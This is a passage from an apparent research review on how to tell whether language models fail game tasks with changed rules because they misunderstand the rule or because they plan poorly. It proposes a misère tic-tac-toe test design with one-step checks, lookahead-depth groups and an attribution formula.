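In three cases where the model had tried to walk into a wall, the researchers also asked it whether that direction was blocked, and each time it correctly said yes. This rules out an inability to read the grid. But they asked in a separate run, so the model may have checked the wall only because of the question. The refutations in atomic chess are stronger evidence because they appear in the same trace as the move.

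Three cases are also too few to show how common the problem is. On 33 positions chosen for studying failures, the model answered 94% of the questions about walls correctly, so three correct answers in a row are not surprising.

To find when the model's choice settled, the researchers stopped its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. In the median case, the choice stopped changing about halfway through the trace. The preferred move changed from good to bad 161 times. In 66 of these cases, the model gave correct answers throughout about the four neighboring cells, the key and the door. Its choice could therefore get worse while its knowledge of those facts stayed the same.

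The written reasoning still strongly influenced the move. When the researchers added a sentence saying the model's second choice was correct, the model usually switched to it. It switched every time when it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice only 9.6% of the time.

This is similar to the test proposed earlier for atomic chess, in which a researcher deletes a refutation and sees whether the move changes. A refutation may have less effect than the added sentence, however, because it only identifies what to avoid, while the added sentence named a move.

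### What carries over to a changed rule

Neither study replaces a familiar rule. The bandit task comes close in one respect, because the UCB rule requires the model to try new buttons, while the model tends to press those that have given high rewards. The task has no version in which the rule and the tendency agree, so the effect of this conflict remains unmeasured.

Arghal and colleagues' grids are a closer parallel. When the agent needed a key to open a door, it reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. Asking the model "Do you need the key to reach the goal?" would have helped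 to test this, because the correct answer is yes with the door and no without it.

The loss could be split in the same way when the uncertainty is about a rule instead of a position. For example, on the misère tic-tac-toe board described at the start, square 3 wins under the default rule, square 6 wins under the changed rule, and square 9 loses under both. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, assuming best play afterward.

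| Belief that the changed rule applies | Loss from acting against the belief, square 3 | Loss from acting against the belief, square 9 | Loss from uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 0% | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A model that is sure of the changed rule and still plays square 3 loses 2 points by acting against its belief, so misunderstanding can't be the reason. A model that missed the change entirely plays the same square with no loss of either kind, and only a comparison with the true rule reveals its mistake. In the first row, playing square 3 out of habit and playing square 9 without looking ahead both lose 2 points, so the size of the loss doesn't distinguish habit from poor planning.

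## How the cases compare, and how to build a sound check

None of the seven cases combines a changed rule, a one-step check and a whole game played to win. A case that covered two studies has two rows in the table.

| Task | Changes a familiar rule? | What the check covered | Length of play | Explanations left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, chess openings and SET | Yes | One step; restatement for chess | None | Habit, or errors in applying the rule repeatedly |
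| Games simulated from written rules | No | One step | Up to 10 moves, with no need to win | Poor state tracking, or silent correction of odd rules |
| Atomic chess | Yes | Play without the rule; refutations in traces | One move | Habit, or weak play in a less familiar game |
| Sliding puzzle | No | Nothing, but the prompt listed the legal moves | Up to 50 moves | Weak planning, or no memory of earlier moves |
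| Household and customer-service tasks | In small parts of the study | Facts | One action | Habit, poor planning, or failure to combine facts |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a quiz | No | Rules, payoffs and the record of play | 100 rounds | Wrong predictions about the opponent, or other aims |
| Repeated games with changed payoffs | Yes | Nothing | 16 or 24 rounds | Misread payoffs, wrong predictions, or other aims |
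| Bandit task | No | One step, as a written calculation | 50 presses | Reluctance to explore, or confusion about untried buttons |
| Grid world | No | Facts, estimated from internal activity | About 16 moves per run | Other preferences, or poor estimates of beliefs |

The studies that both changed a familiar rule and checked understanding tested only single moves or no play at all. Georgousis and colleagues had models play many rounds under changed payoffs, but didn't ask the models about those payoffs. The other long tasks kept their usual rules. The refuted moves Co and Konuganti found in atomic chess are the best evidence that a model can understand a changed rule and still not act on it, but they concern one move at a time.

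### The closest existing study

No study published by early December 2026 seems to combine all three elements. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with several levels of checks and repeated play by the same model. But its game is new, so a model has no default rule to fall back on.

In the game, two companies race to develop AI. Each round, both choose a safe or an unsafe step. An unsafe step moves a company further and earns it more right away. The race lasts at least five rounds and then ends at random. The company in front wins a large prize, but the more unsafe steps it took, the more likely it is to lose everything.

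Pham and colleagues put questions about the game to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model, and collected 685 answers.

| Question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Score a finished race | 53.3% |
| Work out the current state from the record | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a round | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

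Looking up a payoff and updating the state both require applying the rules once, yet scores on the two differ by 78 points. A one-step check therefore has to cover each operation that play requires. The model also followed the requested answer format only 32.1% of the time, although the researchers could recover an answer from every reply. Scoring format and content together would have greatly understated the model's understanding.

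The same model played hundreds of races, but it couldn't keep track of the race, so Pham and colleagues declined to interpret its choices as strategy, which seems right to me. A comparable test with a familiar game would also show how much of the difficulty comes from the new rule.

### A design for misère tic-tac-toe

Misère tic-tac-toe, where three in a row loses, is small enough for a program to find the best moves in every position, so a researcher can grade every answer exactly.

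The test begins with a restatement check. "How can a player win this game?" is a good question because the model can't copy the answer straight from the rule. The answer is "by completing a row" under the default rule and "when the opponent completes one" under the changed rule.

A model may also fail because the rules are badly written. *GENSTRAT* (2026), which tests models on newly generated games, guards against this by having a model from another family rebuild each game from its rulebook alone. The researchers also clarified single sentences in 12 games, and only one clarification changed any model's decisions. It was to an auction sentence they already knew to be a problem. If a rulebook passes such a test, its wording probably explains little of the bad play.

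The next checks are one-step questions about conflict positions. The model is shown a board and a move that completes a row, and has to say who wins. A model that ignores the rule change gets every answer wrong, and one that guesses between the players gets about half right. A separate set of questions, with moves that complete no row, would catch a model that always names the mover's opponent as the winner.

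The researcher should shuffle the answer options and the lists of legal moves. In *Legal Is Not Good*, a small Llama model chose the first listed option in 66% of its decisions, while random choice would have picked it in 27%.

The boards should come from real games as well as random ones, because some rules matter mainly in good play. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) gives an example from a small board game with a 100-move limit. When a competent program played itself, 43% of games reached the limit, compared with 3% of random games. A check based only on random games would rarely test the rule for deciding the winner at the limit.

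If a model fails the one-step checks, the researcher can repeat them with invented tags for the winner and loser, as Alam did. When the models in that study reasoned step by step, they scored 85.0% under the usual rules and 74.1% under the reversed ones. With the tags, they scored 84.8% and 84.1%. If a model's errors disappear when the tags are used, it can apply the rule.

### Grouping positions by lookahead

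The third part of the test groups positions by *lookahead depth*, which is how many moves, counting both players', a player must examine to tell the best moves from the others. In a one-move position, the player only has to avoid completing a row. The misère position analyzed at the start, where X wins by taking square 6, requires examining two moves.

The position one move earlier in that game needs three. O has not yet taken square 8, and it is O's turn.

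| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1: X | 2: X | 3 |
| 4: X | 5: O | 6 |
| 7: O | 8 | 9 |

Taking square 3 completes O's diagonal and loses at once. The other three squares are safe for now, but only one of them wins:

- If O takes 8, X takes 6. O then has to take 3 or 9, and either completes a line.
- If O takes 9, X again takes 6. O has to take 3 or 8, and either completes a line.
- If O takes 6, X can take 8 or 9. O takes the other one, and X has to complete the top row with square 3.

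A player who looks only at O's move and X's reply can't tell these squares apart, because nobody has to complete a line until the third move.

The fourth part tests the same depth groups under the default rule. It can't simply reuse the boards, because a board's depth depends on the rule. The board above needs three moves of lookahead under the changed rule but only one under the default rule, where O wins immediately by taking square 3. Comparing scores on the same boards under the two rules would mix the effect of the rule with the effect of depth.

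The default groups therefore need their own boards, with about the same number of empty squares. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, seeing the need to block takes two moves of lookahead, and winning by making two threats at once takes three. Testing the original boards under both rules is still useful because it shows whether the model has trouble with those particular boards.

A model may also remember blocks and double threats from its training instead of working them out. Rada and Lisý tried to prevent this by leaving out the game's name and replacing X and O with B and W, but the models often recognized disguised games from the rules. A high score under the default rule is therefore weak evidence that a model can look ahead. If the same model fails under the changed rule on positions that require looking ahead, it may have been unable to plan under the default rule too.

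### Supplying the consequences

In the fifth part, the prompt gives the new board after each legal move, and the winner if that move ends the game. The model no longer has to apply the rule to its own next move, but it still has to work out the opponent's replies. As with a list of legal moves, the researcher should supply these results under both rules.

Pham and colleagues tried something similar in their race. A card listed the immediate payoff, progress and risk for each combination of choices, without revealing what the opponent would do. With the card, the share of unsafe steps rose from 52.0% to 60.8%, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped and the average payoff hardly changed. Only 3.3% of first-round choices differed, so most of the divergence came later. Small early differences can grow in repeated play, so it makes sense to test the card on fixed positions before using it in whole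 games.

Longer prompts can also affect play, so a control prompt should contain equally long text without the results. *Witness* (2026) uses such a control in puzzle games where players normally have to discover the rules. Compared with general advice of the same length, a card stating the rules raised Claude Opus 5's score by 34 points to 97.8, and the model solved every level. Another model still had substantial trouble when given the rules, so an aid that removes one model's main problem can leave most of another's.

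Finally, the model plays whole games. It should keep its record and reasoning from move to move, so that lost memory isn't mistaken for bad planning, as may have happened in the sliding puzzle. Because best play leads to a draw, counting how often a move preserves the best result still available is a better measure than the win rate. *Move first, and become unbeatable* also describes a variant in which both players mark X and whoever completes a row loses. In that variant, the first player can always force a win by starting in the center, so the result of a game is more informative.

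### The attribution rule

If the performance gap between the two rules already appears in the one-step checks, this suggests that the model has trouble understanding or applying the changed rule. A gap that grows with depth suggests a planning problem only if it is larger than expected from one-step errors, after accounting for the model's performance at the same depth under the default rule.

Both conditions fit into one prediction:

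predicted score = default score at the same depth × (one-step accuracy, changed rule / one-step accuracy, default rule)^*n*

Here *n* is the number of times a player has to apply the rule to choose a move. In a one-move position, *n* is about 1. To confirm that square 6 wins in the two-move position, X has to see that 6 completes no line and that both of O's replies complete one, so *n* is 3. For O's winning move in the three-move position, *n* is 6. The formula treats errors as independent, as the earlier calculations of compounding errors did.

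The numbers in this example are invented. Three models each score 198 out of 200, or 99%, on one-step checks under the default rule. Under the changed rule, model A scores 140 out of 200, and models B and C each score 190. Each model then gets 200 positions at each depth.

| | One move | Two moves | Three moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models, default rule | 98% | 92% | 85% |
| Model A, changed rule | 69% | 64% | 60% |
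| Model B, changed rule | 94% | 80% | 67% |
| Model C, changed rule | 94% | 62% | 40% |
| Prediction for B and C | 94% | 81% | 66% |

Model A's scores are about 70% of the default scores at every depth, including one step. This is what we would see if it returned to the old rule in three positions out of ten and otherwise played normally, so a planning problem isn't needed to explain its results.

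Model B does worse as depth increases, and its gap widens from 4 points to 18. Its scores match the prediction, so small errors in applying the rule are enough to explain them. The widening gap alone therefore doesn't show that the model plans badly under the changed rule.

At three moves, Model C scores 40%, well below the predicted 66% and not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four squares. Its problem is probably in looking ahead or in choosing moves that serve the goal.

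The conclusion about model C depends on how precisely the researcher knows its one-step accuracy. For 190 passes out of 200, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard uncertainty range for a proportion, runs from 91.0% to 97.3%. Raising the accuracy to the sixth power magnifies that uncertainty. Even if the 99% is exact, the predicted score at three moves could range from 51% to 77%.

Model C's score of 40% has a range of about 34% to 47%, which is still below the predicted range. A model that scored 55% would fall inside the predicted range, so the researcher couldn't blame its score on planning. With 1,900 passes out of 2,000, the predicted range would narrow to between 62% and 70%. But tic-tac-toe has only 765 distinct positions if rotated and reflected copies are excluded, and those copies are not independent tests, so precise results may require a larger board.

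The one-step accuracy also comes from different boards from those the model has to plan on. For some positions, the researcher should ask separately about every move in the lookahead, including the replies. The results of those moves together determine the best move, so the questions meet the sufficiency condition of Li and colleagues. If model C answers them all correctly and still chooses the wrong square, the error can't be due to an inability to apply the rule to those moves.

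The researcher should set the depth groups, the value of *n* and the cutoffs before seeing any results. In *Legal Is Not Good*, the written plan included a prediction that the small models would beat random play, so nobody could later describe their losses as expected.

### Asking may change the play

A question about the rule may remind the model of it. If the model then plays better, its correct answer isn't good evidence of what it understood when nobody asked.

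*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* shows that a check can lead a model to use knowledge it would otherwise have left out of a decision. In one experiment, GPT-4, now an old model, played a game in which two players earn points only by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. GPT-4's partner alternated between the two options. GPT-4 could predict the alternation but kept choosing its own favorite. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing.

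Other text in a conversation can also affect a model's moves. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test based on the board game Ludo, Qwen-Plus changed its decision 33% of the time when the prompt mentioned an earlier conflict between the players, although the board was the same. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) reports that a very small model, SmolLM2-360M, repeated a failed Connect Four move 97% of the time when the conversation quoted it and 73% when the feedback was more abstract. So a wrong answer to a check might harm later play if it stays in the conversation.

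The solution is to compare three conditions:

1. The model answers the check in one conversation and plays in another.
2. It answers the check and then plays in the same conversation.
3. It plays without any check.

The model sees the same text before playing in the first and third conditions, so any difference between their scores is noise. The models in *GENSTRAT* gave the same answer to an identical prompt only 88% to 97% of the time. If the second condition's score differs from the other two by more than this noise, the difference shows the effect of asking. An unrelated question of similar length would help show whether the content of the check matters.

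A check in a separate conversation leaves the play undisturbed, but it doesn't show what the model understood while playing. However, if the model answers correctly in nearly all of many separate conversations that start with the same rules, it is unlikely to have misunderstood them in most of its games. If a check in the same conversation as the game improves play, this suggests that the model could use the rule but didn't do so reliably without a reminder.

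### Selecting the trials that pass

If researchers discard the trials in which a model fails the check and look for planning errors in the rest, the remaining trials may be unusual, because the things that make a check easy can also make the game easy.

Suppose 500 positions are easy and 500 are hard. A model passes the check on 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. It chooses the right move on 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, whether or not it passed the check.

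| Trials | Number | Right moves |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 65% |
| Check passed | 775 | 71% |
| Check failed | 225 | 46% |

Passing the check seems to improve play by 25 points, but it makes no difference within either kind of position. If the model passes every check under the default rule and plays equally well under that rule, its default score is 65%. After the researcher removes the failed trials, the changed rule looks easier than the default.

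Filtering also discards successes. In the study by Li and colleagues, the six most accurate systems still chose the right action in 62% to 70% of the situations where they had missed a fact. Some of those actions may have been lucky, and others may not have depended on the fact they missed.

Similarly, if a study includes only models that pass the check, and only the strongest pass, its results may not hold for the models that failed. A single pass mark may also hide a specific weakness. *Indirect tipping* (2026) screened models with questions about the rules, the record and the payoffs of a naming game. All of them did well overall, but most had trouble counting how often a player had used a particular name, which matters only if good play requires counting.

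If a model can't follow the game, as in the study by Pham and colleagues, it makes little sense to explain its moves as strategy, so there is a good argument for some kind of filter. Researchers can filter without discarding data by reporting the scores for all trials first, then separately for passes and failures at each depth. If the filter is meant to select models, it should use different questions from those used to measure one-step accuracy. Otherwise, models that passed partly by luck will seem more accurate than they are.

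### Unable to plan, or not playing to win?

Model C passed the checks but did badly when it had to look ahead. It may be unable to look that far ahead, or it may be able to but not choose its moves to win. Its score alone is not enough to tell which.

The most direct test is to give the model the same three-move positions and tell it to work through the opponent's replies before choosing a move. If its score rises from 40% to 80%, the model can look ahead but doesn't do so on its own. If the score stays near 40%, the model probably can't look ahead that far, at least with this prompt.

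The request may also teach the model how to solve the problem. A model that succeeds only after receiving a list of steps has shown that it can follow a procedure, but not that it can plan. So the researcher should compare a detailed request with a short one, such as "Look three moves ahead before you choose." Success with the short request is much better evidence that the model could already plan. Requesting an equally long but irrelevant analysis would test whether extra writing alone helps.

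Another useful test is to remind the model of the goal just before it moves, without giving any advice about planning. Improvement would suggest that the model had stopped taking the goal into account. The reminder must not include a sub-goal, because finding the next sub-goal is part of planning. This is why JEV's improvement in household tasks when Li and colleagues supplied a sub-goal doesn't show that it had been ignoring the final goal.

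A model's wrong moves provide more evidence. In the three-move position, squares 8 and 9 both avoid an immediate loss, so a model that can't look further ahead has no rule-based reason to prefer either. If, across many positions, it nearly always chooses the square that blocks an opponent's row, it is following a habit or another aim. *LUDOBENCH* found that DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku both followed Ludo's rules almost perfectly but consistently used opposite strategies.

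| Lookahead on request | Wrong moves in ordinary play | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | No clear pattern | The model can't look that far ahead |
| Fails | Mostly one kind | It can't look that far ahead and relies on a habit |
| Succeeds | No clear pattern | It can look ahead but often doesn't |
| Succeeds | Mostly one kind | A habit or another aim determines its choice |

Even the last row doesn't show whether the model is acting from habit or pursuing another aim. Giving the model a different goal, such as playing for a draw, can help. A model acting from habit should make the same moves as before, while one that pursues the goals it is given should change its moves to suit the new goal.

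GPT-4's play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how easily an observer can mistake the pursuit of one goal for a failure to pursue another. GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that had defected once and then always cooperated. Even when the researchers told it in advance how the partner would play, so that it didn't have to notice the change itself, it defected in every round, which earns the most points against such a partner. When they told it instead that the other player could make mistakes, it began to cooperate again in the third round. GPT-4 was therefore able to resume cooperating, and its continued defection was consistent with trying to earn as many points as possible.
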